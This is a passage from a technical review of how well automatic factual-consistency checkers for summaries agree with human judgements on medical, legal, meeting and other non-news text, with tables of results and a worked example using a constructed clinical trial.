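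The researchers attribute this to the unusual number of claims in BBC summaries that appear nowhere in the article, which the entailment checkers may detect poorly. That is plausible, but other things also changed. BBC summaries have one sentence instead of about three, FactCC had been trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and only one type of summariser, a pointer-generator network, produced summaries for both datasets.

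They also removed one class of error at a time to see how the correlations changed. FactCC was the best checker at detecting errors within a single statement, such as a wrong participant or verb, but was almost useless on errors in the links between statements, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or events in the wrong order. DAE handled those errors best, and both question-answering checkers handled them badly. A checker's agreement with people therefore depends partly on which errors a dataset contains. Since Ramprasad and colleagues found a different mix of errors in bills and papers than in news, we should expect some change in agreement even if the vocabulary of law and medicine caused no difficulty.

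### Reviews of medical studies

Combining the results of many medical studies into a conclusion is harder than summarising a single paper. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) collected summaries from six systems that had attempted this for Cochrane reviews, a respected series of systematic reviews. Two annotators with biomedical training compared 597 summaries with the reviews' human-written conclusions, checking, among other things, whether the patients, treatment, outcome and direction of effect matched. Five people also compared pairs of summaries and chose the one closer to the human conclusion.

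The researchers then ranked the six systems by each automatic metric and by each human judgement. A rank of 1 is best.

| System | ROUGE (word overlap) | "NLI" similarity | PIO-Overlap | People: patients, treatment, outcome | People: pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
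| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The NLI metric ranks SciSpace first of the six systems, while people rank it last. The NLI ranking has a Spearman correlation of -0.71 with the human ranking for patients, treatment and outcome, and the ROUGE ranking has a correlation of -0.66. Both correlations are about zero when the human ranking is based on pairwise choices. PIO-Overlap, which extracts phrases for the patients, treatment and outcome and counts how many match, has a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking for patients, treatment and outcome. With only six systems, these correlations can change a good deal if one system changes place.

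All seven metrics score a summary by how well it matches the human conclusion, not by whether the source supports it, so none is a factuality checker in the sense used here. The NLI metric uses a model trained on entailment data to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the two lists are. Despite its name, it never estimates whether one text supports the other, so a summary that reverses a treatment's effect could still score well. STS and ClaimVer work the same way but use models trained on other data. Delta-EI comes closest to a factuality metric. It estimates the direction of the evidence for each treatment and outcome, and compares the estimates for the summary with those for the human conclusion. On single summaries, its scores were almost unrelated to people's judgements of direction (-0.06, where a negative value is expected because lower scores are better).

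The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues shows that common summary metrics can rank medical summarization systems badly, but it did not test question-answering or entailment checkers. One reason for the bad rankings was that the systems had picked up stock phrases from their training data, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". Some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries. Such a phrase will often match the wording of the human-written conclusion, whether or not it is true of the treatment.

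Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, tested entailment checkers that compare summaries with their sources. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral-7B summarised the claims of about 25 studies per topic. For 27 topics, two biomedical experts read the summaries alongside ten of the original abstracts per topic and rated from 1 to 5 how accurately each summary reflected each abstract's main claim. One of the checkers, FIZZ, breaks a summary into small factual statements and tests whether the source entails them. Another, a reversed version of a method called Pyramid, does much the same with statements that GPT-4 extracts.

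Both correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings of factuality. ROUGE, computed against the source, reached a correlation of 0.59, and BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, reached 0.56. GPT-4 reached 0.55 when it answered the same questions as the experts, but a more general GPT-4 rating of faithfulness did poorly.

The medical experts were asked something slightly different from factual consistency, so their ratings don't establish that entailment checkers are worse than counting words in medicine. A summary that leaves a study out cannot accurately reflect that study's claim, so the ratings probably mix accuracy with coverage, and shared words are a decent measure of coverage. The reviews' own abstracts, though written by experts, received the lowest factuality score of all, 2.30 out of 5, which supports this reading. Another problem is that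 the original version of FIZZ scores a summary by its worst statement. Its average for every summariser and setting lay between 0.00 and 0.15, which leaves little room to distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

### Clinical and legal text

Other work on medical text is more favourable to the checkers. *PlainQAFact* (2025) compares eight of them on biomedical summaries written for the general public. On one dataset, CELLS, a purpose-built question-answering checker had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with human labels. Its ROC AUC was significantly higher than that of QuestEval or SummaC, but its lead over QAFactEval and over AlignScore, a newer entailment checker, was not statistically significant. QAFactEval, which is older and was not adapted to medicine, therefore performed fairly well.

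Results vary widely between datasets of the same kind of text. The highest Pearson correlation of any automatic checker was 0.81 on a second dataset, PlainFact, and 0.47 on a third, FareBio. That gap within one field is larger than most gaps between news and bills in Ramprasad and colleagues' table.

Results for legal text are similarly mixed. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) had legal experts label 50 machine-written summaries of Canadian court opinions, and ran the same checkers on these and on several existing datasets. The figures are ROC AUCs out of 100.

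| Checker | BBC news | CNN/Daily Mail | Several news articles at once | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.7 | 69.5 | 46.7 | 73.5 |
| InFusE | 68.5 | 72.5 | 54.1 | 63.4 |
| MiniCheck | 75.0 | 72.6 | 48.7 | 61.3 |

All three are entailment-style checkers. Two of them do clearly worse on court opinions than on single news stories, as the results on bills would suggest, but AlignScore does not, and on government reports it reached 87.0, higher than on any news. The worst results in the table are on news summaries that combine several articles, where all three checkers are close to guessing. So the checkers did poorly when the sources were longer and made up of several articles, even though the subject and vocabulary were familiar.

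The legal scores come from only fifty summaries and were sensitive to small changes in method. AlignScore cuts a long source into chunks and keeps the score of the best-matching chunk for each summary sentence. When Zhong and Litman cut the opinions along the top-level divisions of their argument, AlignScore's result dropped from 73.5 to 59.4. When they kept the original chunks but gave some summary sentences more weight than others, it rose from 73.5 to 76.6. A single figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker works on legal text.

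Legal documents also produced the largest score changes when Mujahid and colleagues edited summaries without changing their meaning. Among the checkers, AlignScore's scores changed most, followed by those of SummaC-ZS and UniEval. The test uses no human judgements, so it measures how stable the scores are, not how well they agree with people. Still, readers would presumably give the edited summaries the same verdict as the originals, so a checker whose score changes will match readers' verdicts less reliably.

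Two other studies report poor agreement but include no news for comparison. *KoBLEX* (2025) tests metrics on answers to legal questions that require several steps of reasoning. An existing faithfulness score had a Pearson correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for word overlap, although the human judges agreed well with one another. *LOOMSUM* (2026) tests metrics on summaries of long documents that combine text with tables. AlignScore and SummaC agreed less with people than a metric made for the task did, and the gap was clearest on whether a summary connects the numbers to the right part of the narrative. The comparison probably favours that metric because it comes from the same paper.

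### The same summarisers in six domains

Most of these comparisons change the summarisers or the judges along with the text. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, avoided this. They took 25 documents from each of six domains, had the same eight systems summarise all of them in English, and collected human judgements from crowd workers in the same way throughout. That makes 200 summaries per domain. These are the Pearson correlations with the human scores for consistency:

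| Checker | News | Medical papers | Government reports | Booking conversations | Meetings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| MiniCheck | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Medical papers are no harder than news here, and MiniCheck does better on them. They come from the same PubMed collection that Ramprasad and colleagues used, where QAFactEval's correlation was 0.09, compared with 0.53 on news. But all three checkers do worse on conversations. *UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark of nine domains, also reports that automatic evaluators are weak in particular domains.

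One of the eight summarisers probably explains much of the contrast on PubMed. The workers judged only 12% of the content of the medical summaries by mT5, an older model, to be consistent, against an average of about 81% for the other seven systems. A checker can get a high correlation just by recognising mT5's bad summaries. Let $p$ be the share of summaries from the bad system, $d$ the difference between its average human score and everyone else's, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of human scores within each group. A checker that gave mT5's summaries one score and all the others a higher one would have a Pearson correlation of

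$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{p(1-p)\,d^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

With $p = 1/8$, $d = 0.69$ and an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.25, this gives 0.67, even if the checker cannot tell a good summary from a slightly flawed one. Ramprasad and colleagues had no summariser that bad, so their checkers had to detect occasional errors in mostly sound text, which is closer to how people would use a checker today.

The same argument makes the poor results on conversations more convincing. The workers judged 4% of mT5's meeting summaries and 0% of its interview summaries consistent, so the checkers could have had the same easy gain there, but they still agreed with people less than they did on news.

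The two studies also differ in their judges. Before deciding, Min and colleagues' crowd workers saw a language model's arguments for and against each summary sentence, along with a third verdict from the same model. When two specialists checked a sample, the workers' labels had a balanced accuracy of 93%, so the labels seem good. But people who read a model's arguments may share some of its mistakes, and a checker built on a similar model might make the same ones, which would raise the apparent agreement. The judges agreed with one another least on medical papers (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, compared with 0.67 for news), where the checkers did well, so disagreement among the judges doesn't explain the pattern.

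Even with the same summarisers and judging procedure, meeting transcripts differ from news stories because they are usually longer, they have many speakers, and a claim in the summary may depend on remarks that are far apart. The eight systems also made more errors on meetings than on news. To find out which of these differences lowers agreement, researchers would need to change one while keeping the summaries and human labels the same, for example by giving a checker only the relevant part of a transcript.

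*A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) tests checkers on summaries of the hospital stays of patients with HIV. Annotators compared the summaries with the patients' notes and marked items as incorrect, missing from the summary or absent from the notes. Scores from checkers that had not been trained on clinical text correlated well with these judgements, although the checkers relied too much on how closely a summary copied the notes. Most did best when given one summary sentence at a time with only the few relevant passages of the notes. That suggests the length of the source matters even within one domain, but the study has no news summaries, so it cannot show how much of the gap in agreement between news and other text the shorter input would close.

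## Entailment models trained on short text pairs

Entailment models are trained on pairs of short texts but then have to judge a summary against a whole document. This is the oldest explanation for poor agreement outside news, and it fits the benefit of shorter input on hospital summaries. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) attributes the disappointing results of ready-made NLI models as checkers to the shift from NLI data to summaries and to the models' reliance on shared words. NLI data differs from summaries in several ways, of which length is the easiest to measure.

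### Long sources and fused sentences

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, give the lengths of the texts in five common training datasets. (SNLI is an older collection of sentence pairs.)

| Training data | Average premise (tokens) | Range of the middle 80% | Average hypothesis (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17 | 9–27 | 10 |
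| MNLI | 28 | 9–50 | 13 |
| VitaminC | 43 | 19–72 | 18 |
| FEVER | 48 | 21–82 | 13 |
| ANLI | 80 | 53–111 | 13 |

Zhang and colleagues compare these with two collections of human-labelled summaries. AggreFact pools nine older sets of summaries of CNN, Daily Mail and BBC stories, which average 439 tokens. DiverSumm, which Zhang and colleagues assembled, has 563 summaries of chemistry papers, arXiv papers, government reports, meetings and groups of news articles. Its sources average 2,566 tokens, about 32 times the length of the average premise in ANLI.

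Training pairs also contain little irrelevant text, so models get little practice ignoring it. When Zhang and colleagues used whole documents as premises, most of the summary sentences that people had marked consistent got entailment scores close to zero. Schuster and colleagues found that their model also did much worse as hypotheses got longer, probably because longer texts are more likely to contain several claims. Zhong and Litman report that MiniCheck did badly on long summaries and attribute this to its being designed for short statements.

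SummaC's sentence-by-sentence scoring assumes that a single source sentence contains all the evidence. To see how often this holds, Zhang and colleagues used a program that picked, for each summary sentence, the source sentences that together covered most of its words. Depending on the dataset, between 18% and 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases the source sentences did not fit within a window of five, so giving the model a paragraph instead of a sentence would not have been enough. In 64% of the cases in government reports and 71% of those in chemistry papers, they were spread over 15 sentences or more. (Matching words is a rough way to find evidence, since a source sentence can share words with a summary and contribute nothing to it.)

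### Why no single sentence supports the Lufthansa summary

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BBC article about a strike at Lufthansa. A summariser wrote one sentence claiming that the airline had launched a new legal challenge to its pilots' strike and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The table gives entailment scores for the original sentence and for each of its two claims after a program split them. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores for readability, so only their relative sizes matter.

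| Source sentence (shortened) | Original summary sentence | Legal challenge only | Cancelled flights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa lost an appeal in court but is making a further legal challenge | 0.37 | 7.81 | 0.06 |
| The pilots' strike over pay will affect around 100,000 passengers | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.74 |
| The strike is part of a long-running pay dispute | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| A separate cabin crew dispute at Eurowings cancelled more than 60 flights | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
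| Highest of the other six sentences | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Every score in the first column is low. The sentence about the court mentions the legal challenge but not the flights, and the sentence about passengers mentions the strike but not the legal challenge. After the split, the court sentence scores over ten times as high as any other sentence for the legal challenge. The claim about flights still has no good match because the article doesn't give the number of cancelled Lufthansa flights.

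The human annotators marked the summary inconsistent, so the low scores in the first column give the right verdict. But the scores would probably have been low even if the article had confirmed the 1,000 flights in a separate sentence. A sentence-by-sentence checker therefore has trouble distinguishing a summary sentence that combines two true facts from one that contains a false fact.

Retrieving a fixed number of source sentences and joining them into one premise partly solves the problem. Retrieving three for the original summary sentence would return those about the passengers, the court and the Eurowings dispute, which concerns a different strike. Splitting the summary sentence into separate claims before retrieval gives the program a better chance of finding the right evidence for each. Even then, checking the claim about the legal challenge requires two source sentences, because the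 one about the court does not mention the pilots.

### How InFusE chooses its evidence

Zhang and colleagues built InFusE, an entailment checker that varies the amount of evidence for each summary sentence. It uses an NLI model trained on MNLI and VitaminC.

1. The model scores every source sentence as a premise for the summary sentence. It then swaps the two, with the summary sentence as premise, and scores every pair again.
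2. InFusE adds the two entailment probabilities for each source sentence and ranks the source sentences by the total.
3. The top sentence becomes the premise, and the model estimates the probability that the pair is neutral.
4. InFusE adds the next sentence in the ranking to the premise and runs the model again. If the neutral probability falls, it keeps the sentence and repeats this step.
5. If the neutral probability stays the same or rises, InFusE discards the last sentence and stops. The entailment probability for the remaining premise is the score of the summary sentence.
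6. The average over all summary sentences is the score of the summary.

If $R_i$ is the premise made of the first $i$ sentences in the ranking and $s$ is the summary sentence, InFusE stops at the first $i$ for which

$$P(\text{neutral}\mid R_i, s) \ge P(\text{neutral}\mid R_{i-1}, s)$$

and returns $P(\text{entailment}\mid R_{i-1}, s)$. Suppose the neutral probability is 0.70 with one sentence, 0.45 with two and 0.50 with three. InFusE would then keep two. The idea is that relevant evidence moves the model towards entailment or contradiction, and irrelevant evidence moves it back towards neutral.

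The swap in the first step helps when a source sentence supports only part of a summary sentence. One article quotes the rugby league club Wigan Warriors: "We will be making no appeal." The summary adds the player's name, the length of his ban and the reason for it. The entailment probability from source to summary is 0.004, because the quotation contains none of these details. From summary to source it is 0.930, so the swap moves the quotation up the ranking.

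A second version of InFusE also splits the summary sentences, using a language model fine-tuned on examples that GPT-3 had split. Each original sentence then gets the lowest score among its parts, so one unsupported claim is enough to lower the whole sentence's score.

InFusE can stop adding evidence too early, because the neutral probability may rise once and then fall again with more evidence. It also runs the NLI model more than twice as often as SummaC-ZS. The average number of source sentences it kept ranged from 1.8 on CNN and Daily Mail to 4.9 on arXiv.

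### Results on DiverSumm

The table gives ROC AUCs out of 100. The whole-document checker splits the source into pieces that fit the model and averages their scores. SENTLI, by Schuster and colleagues, joins a fixed number of the most strongly entailing and contradicting source sentences into one premise.

| Checker | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Chemistry papers | Meetings | arXiv papers | Government reports | Several news articles |
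|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 72.8 | 64.4 | 50.2 | 37.1 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 44.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 67.8 | 72.1 | 53.1 | 51.1 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 53.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 70.3 | 74.5 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 69.4 | 79.4 | 50.2 |
| SENTLI | 73.6 | 75.8 | 50.1 | 47.6 | 64.5 | 79.7 | 46.6 |
| InFusE | 73.4 | 76.2 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 71.4 | 80.5 | 53.2 |
| InFusE, split sentences | 73.2 | 73.3 | 59.3 | 53.2 | 73.9 | 80.1 | 49.4 |

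SummaC-ZS performs close to chance on chemistry papers and meetings, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar vocabulary and genre. But it does better on government reports than on either set of single news stories. It is also at chance on summaries that combine several news articles, which they attribute to repetition among the articles. They did not test either explanation.

The comparison with news is a little less striking than it looks. The CNN and Daily Mail figure is the average of seven subsets, and SummaC-ZS scores only 25 on one of them. Every checker's score on that subset is a multiple of 1/24, as would happen if the scores were based on only 24 pairs of summaries, such as those formed by matching four consistent summaries with six inconsistent ones. Without that subset, the SummaC-ZS average rises from 74.5 to 82.8, slightly above its score on government reports. Its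 score on BBC stories remains well below both.

DiverSumm is also small. Its five sets average about 113 summaries each, and for $n_1$ consistent and $n_2$ inconsistent summaries the standard error of a ROC AUC near chance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}},$$

or 5.5 points if the classes are equal in size and more if they are not. The SummaC-ZS results on chemistry, meetings and multiple news articles therefore can't be reliably distinguished from guessing or from one another. The result on government reports is clearly better than all three.

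Source length doesn't explain the pattern either. From the shortest sources to the longest, the whole-document checker, which length should hurt most, scores 44.8 on groups of news articles, 37.1 on meetings, 79.2 on government reports, 62.8 on arXiv papers and 50.2 on chemistry papers. Its score on government reports is within 1.3 points of the best in the table, although the reports are about four times as long as a CNN story.

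The results correspond more closely to which systems generated the summaries. The checkers did best on summaries of government reports and arXiv papers, which came from two older summarisers, PEGASUS and BART. They did worst on the meeting and multi-article summaries, which came from three systems, including GPT-3.5. Those last two datasets also have a stricter labelling rule, which counts a summary as consistent only if it was rated 5 out of 5. With so few datasets, it is impossible to separate the effects of the summariser, the labels and the kind of text.

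In *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022), researchers tried several versions of an entailment checker on arXiv papers and abandoned them because they had "almost no discriminative ability". Choosing better evidence helps on scientific papers. On the arXiv papers in DiverSumm, the ROC AUC rises from 62.8 with whole documents to 73.9 with InFusE and split sentences, and splitting raises SENTLI's from 64.5 to 76.4.

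Overall, though, matching the sizes of the texts more closely recovers only part of the loss. The whole-document checker averages 68.6 on the two news columns and 54.8 on the five sets in DiverSumm. InFusE with split sentences averages 73.3 and 63.2, so the gap shrinks from about 14 points to 10. Most methods of choosing evidence also help on news. InFusE without splitting scores 2.4 points higher than SummaC-ZS on single news stories and 1.9 points higher on DiverSumm, so it is a better checker in general but does not close the gap.

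### Training on longer premises

If mismatched training data causes the problem, better-matched data should help, as it did for dialogue when Steen and colleagues added chatty phrases to ANLI examples. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* that premise length is a key difference between NLI data and summaries. They made longer training examples from reading-comprehension tests, which pair a passage with questions and possible answers. The passage became the premise, and a program turned each question and answer into a statement. For example, it turned "What building were the four captives inside on Tuesday?" and the answer "CNN headquarters" into a statement that the captives were in that building.

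They trained the same kind of model on each dataset and tested it on 503 sentences from summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories.

| Training data | Average premise (words) | Questions | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, whole article as premise | 22 | – | 51.9 |
| MNLI, article cut into sentences | 22 | – | 69.9 |
| CosmosQA | 75 | 23,766 | 56.0 |
| DREAM | 110 | 6,116 | 75.7 |
| MultiRC | 252 | 27,243 | 82.0 |
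| RACE | 271 | 87,866 | 86.6 |

Among the reading-comprehension datasets, accuracy rises with passage length. The amount of data can't fully explain this, because DREAM has about a quarter as many questions as CosmosQA but gives much higher accuracy. But the datasets also contain different kinds of questions. RACE includes questions about the whole passage and how to summarise it, which are closer to checking a summary than the commonsense questions in CosmosQA are.

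Later datasets use documents and summaries directly. *DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) combines ANLI, statements made from SQuAD questions, and three collections of news summaries into 942,314 training pairs. They created inconsistent summaries by replacing words, names or a whole sentence in consistent ones. A model given only the hypothesis could do better than chance, presumably because the altered summaries had a recognisable style. To counter this, Yin and colleagues added pairs in which an altered summary does follow from its premise, and pairs in which a genuine summary does not.

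Most premises in the DocNLI dataset have fewer than 150 words, despite its name, because some of its pairs use summaries as premises.

To create more realistic errors, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, extracted who did what from news articles and trained a language model to fill gaps in summary sentences. They then removed the correct phrases from the model's input so that it would fill the gaps incorrectly. From an article about corrupt judges, it produced the claim that many of the children face federal fraud charges, whereas the original summary was about two judges pleading guilty. An NLI model trained on MNLI plus 100,000 of these examples checked consistency better on four benchmarks than one trained on MNLI plus examples from DocNLI, ANLI or FactCC.

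These efforts support the idea that training data matters, but they provide little evidence about other domains. The documents in DocNLI and Falsesum are news stories and Wikipedia passages, and CNN and Daily Mail articles are typically between 250 and 650 words long. Training on these documents would still not prepare a model for the length or vocabulary of a chemistry paper.

Training on long premises is not always necessary, even for news. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) tested an NLI model trained on MNLI and VitaminC with premises of different sizes. On the six news datasets of Laban and colleagues, balanced accuracy was 75.1% with one source sentence at a time and 76.4% with up to 500 tokens of the article. Using the whole summary as a single hypothesis lowered it to 72.3%, so long hypotheses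 did more harm than long premises. Schuster and colleagues also found that, with hypotheses of 20 tokens or fewer, their model could handle premises far longer than those in its training data. Its performance dropped sharply only near the input limit of 512 tokens, where part of the source had to be cut off.

The result from Glover and colleagues varies with the model and the evaluation. Longer premises made some other NLI models considerably worse. On FRANK, the same change from a one-sentence premise to the full article lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.36 to 0.29, even though it raised average balanced accuracy over the six datasets.

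### Finding the evidence in a contract

Schuster and colleagues also tested their model on legal contracts, in a way that separates unfamiliar language from the difficulty of finding evidence. In ContractNLI, each example pairs a short statement with a contract of about 80 sentences, and annotators have marked the sentences that settle whether the statement holds. The researchers ran the model on the marked sentences alone and then on the full contract. The scores are averages of the $F_1$ for entailment and the $F_1$ for contradiction. (For a classifier, $F_1$ combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of true positives that it finds.)

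| Model | Marked sentences supplied | Full contract |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| SENTLI, no training on contracts | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| SENTLI, also trained on contracts | 0.90 | 0.64 |

When given the right sentences, a model that had never trained on contracts did rather well, beating an older model trained on contracts, which scored 0.74. Training on contracts raised the score by about 0.11, which is a fair estimate of how much unfamiliar legal language lowers it. The score fell by about 0.37 when the model had to find the evidence itself. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the first column leaves out all the neutral statements, which makes the task easier, and the score for always choosing the most common label is also higher there.

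Schuster and colleagues raised the model's score on full contracts from 0.42 to 0.53 by joining the five most entailing and five most contradicting sentences and running the model on them again. Some of the loss therefore comes from judging one sentence at a time. The statements checked against the contracts were short and focused, and a summary sentence with several claims would probably be harder to check.

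The stress test by Mujahid and colleagues also suggests that scattered evidence is a problem. They gave each checker the source sentences most similar to a summary sentence, then added the two neighbouring sentences on each side. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the average AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.64, but the average SummaC-ZS score rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. This is unsurprising because SummaC never combines the extra sentences into one premise.

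The checkers' scores on the court judgments and on science-fiction stories also fell for general claims that resembled many parts of the source. On computer science papers, where several papers may repeat the same claim, many checkers' scores rose instead. Without human labels, it is unclear whether scores fell because the checkers missed the evidence or because the general claims were less accurate.

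### A general classifier on biomedical claims

The most direct recent test of a change of domain used a different kind of training data. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a DeBERTa-v3 classifier on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a collection of answers, dialogue replies and summaries, half of them inconsistent versions that ChatGPT wrote on request. The classifier reached an $F_1$ of 0.915 and a ROC AUC of 0.977 on new HaluEval examples, but an $F_1$ of only 0.517 and a ROC AUC of 0.515 on 106 claims from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with evidence from biomedical abstracts.

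The $F_1$ figures exaggerate the fall. The classifier labelled nearly every SciFact claim inconsistent, and its accuracy was 0.349, or 37 out of 106. If 37 of the claims contradict their evidence, labelling all 106 as inconsistent gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 37}{106 + 37} = 0.517,$$

exactly the reported score. The same blanket labelling would get 0.667 on HaluEval, simply because half of its examples are inconsistent. The ROC AUC is the better evidence, and at 0.515 the classifier could hardly rank the biomedical claims at all.

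The failure may be due more to how HaluEval was made than to biomedicine. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text from the question-answering examples, the $F_1$ dropped only from 0.97 to 0.96. The classifier could evidently recognise most of ChatGPT's wrong answers without comparing them with the source, which would not help with claims that ChatGPT did not write. The classifier relied on the source much more for summaries, where the $F_1$ fell from 0.96 to 0.73 without it.

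Chundru and Biswas also trained models on 484 SciFact examples. DeBERTa-v3 reached a ROC AUC of 0.582, or 0.610 when trained on HaluEval first. PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.808. They conclude that the text a model is pretrained on matters most. That is plausible, but DeBERTa-v3 seems to need many more than 484 examples in any domain, since it reached an $F_1$ of only 0.01 on HaluEval after training on 2,100 HaluEval examples. PubMedBERT also has a different architecture, so a BERT model pretrained on general text would be a fairer comparison.

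## Question-answering pipelines built around names and short answers

Question-answering checkers also agree less with people on text outside news, and any stage, from choosing phrases to averaging scores, could contribute. Each stage has its own model or rule, so researchers can replace one stage's model or rule and see how the results change. Fabbri and colleagues did this with QAFactEval on the validation splits of the six news datasets that Laban and colleagues assembled.

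| Stage | Replacement | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full checker | 77.5 |
| Choosing phrases | Names only, instead of all noun phrases | 66.4 |
| Generating questions | Weakest generator | 67.0 |
| Answering | Weakest answering model | 75.7 |
| Comparing answers | Shared words | 71.7 |
| Comparing answers | Exact match | 68.4 |

A poor choice at any stage except answering lowers the score by about ten points. Small differences mean little, because Fabbri and colleagues picked the best combination on the same data. The results also cover only news. Separate tests of phrase selection and answer comparison outside news use conversations, not medical or legal text. The claim that the other stages cause the drop in agreement outside news rests on argument.

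### Choosing what to ask about

Asking only about names works badly even for news, because a news summary contains only about three names on average. Noun phrases (nouns with the words attached to them, such as "the left back") give more than ten answers per summary, but they still don't cover every error. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, studied news summaries in which annotators had marked each unsupported word. About 26% of the marked words were outside any name or noun phrase, and roughly half of these were prepositions and verbs. QAFactEval also drops about 30% of the names and noun phrases it selects, because its questions about them fail a quality filter.

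In medicine and law, the important part of a claim is often a hedge, a condition or a comparison. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of plain-language summaries of medical trials, includes an example. One study's stated aim, according to its abstract, was to find out whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of rats prone to diabetes. In Llama-2's summary, this becomes a claim that raloxifene can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones. The drug, the disease and the fragile bones are all in the abstract, and the error is in the words "can help prevent".

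Dai and colleagues warn that name taggers may not exist for specialised terms. This is less of a problem for checkers that use noun phrases, because a general-purpose parser can probably find "intra-articular morphine" without a list of drugs.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, measured how much the type of error matters. They asked crowd workers to insert a single error into human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories. These are ROC AUCs out of 100 for separating the altered summaries from the originals:

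| Inserted error | QAFactEval | Q2 | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject or object, taken from the article | 77.7 | 71.7 | 58.0 |
| Wrong subject or object, not in the article | 78.4 | 73.1 | 57.5 |
| Wrong verb, taken from the article | 66.7 | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| Wrong verb, not in the article | 73.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| Pronoun or reference to the wrong thing | 58.2 | 57.0 | 50.1 |

Both question-answering checkers do worse on verbs than on subjects and objects, as expected. QAFactEval never asks about a verb directly but still detects many wrong verbs, probably because its questions about nouns repeat the verb. For example, one worker changed a summary to say that the footballer Jordan Henderson "discouraged" a team-mate from following his lead, where the article has "urged". A question such as "Who has Henderson discouraged?" has no answer in the article, so it scores zero. QAFactEval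 also beats SummaC, an entailment checker, on every type of error here, so its bias towards nouns is not a reason to prefer SummaC.

*Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) has the most direct evidence from outside news. Annotators labelled the errors in 1,340 sentences from summaries of chats and meetings, and the researchers tested whether checkers could identify each type of error. QAFactEval's $F_1$ was 0.45 for wrong subjects and objects, 0.23 for wrong times, places and other circumstances, and 0.00 for wrong verbs. The researchers attribute these poor results to QAFactEval asking only about names and noun phrases.

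QAFactEval's zero on verb errors is partly a result of how the researchers ran the test. They inferred the type of error from the grammatical role of the phrase that scored badly, and a noun phrase never has the role of a verb. QAFactEval may therefore have given some sentences with verb errors low scores and still received no credit. The researchers' own method, which does examine verbs, also did poorly on these errors, reaching at most 0.22.

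### A made-up trial

A constructed example shows how the stages interact. The source reads: "The trial assigned 412 patients with heart failure to the drug or a placebo. There were 31 deaths with the drug and 38 with placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant." The summary reads: "In a trial of 412 patients with heart failure, the drug significantly reduced mortality compared with placebo." The checker generates questions about five noun phrases.

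| Phrase | Question | Answer from the source | Score, shared words | Score, synonyms accepted | Score, false premise noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 patients | Who took part in the trial? | 412 patients | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| heart failure | What condition did the patients have? | heart failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| placebo | What was the drug compared with? | placebo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the drug | What significantly reduced mortality? | the drug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
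| mortality | What did the drug significantly reduce? | deaths | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.80** | **1.00** | **0.60** |

The summary's main claim is false, but none of the questions cover whether the reduction was significant. Scoring the answers by shared words gives 0.80, and the only deduction is a mistake, because "deaths" and "mortality" mean the same thing here. A better comparison of answers would therefore give the false summary a perfect score. A correct summary, in which the drug "did not significantly reduce mortality", contains the same five phrases and could get the same scores.

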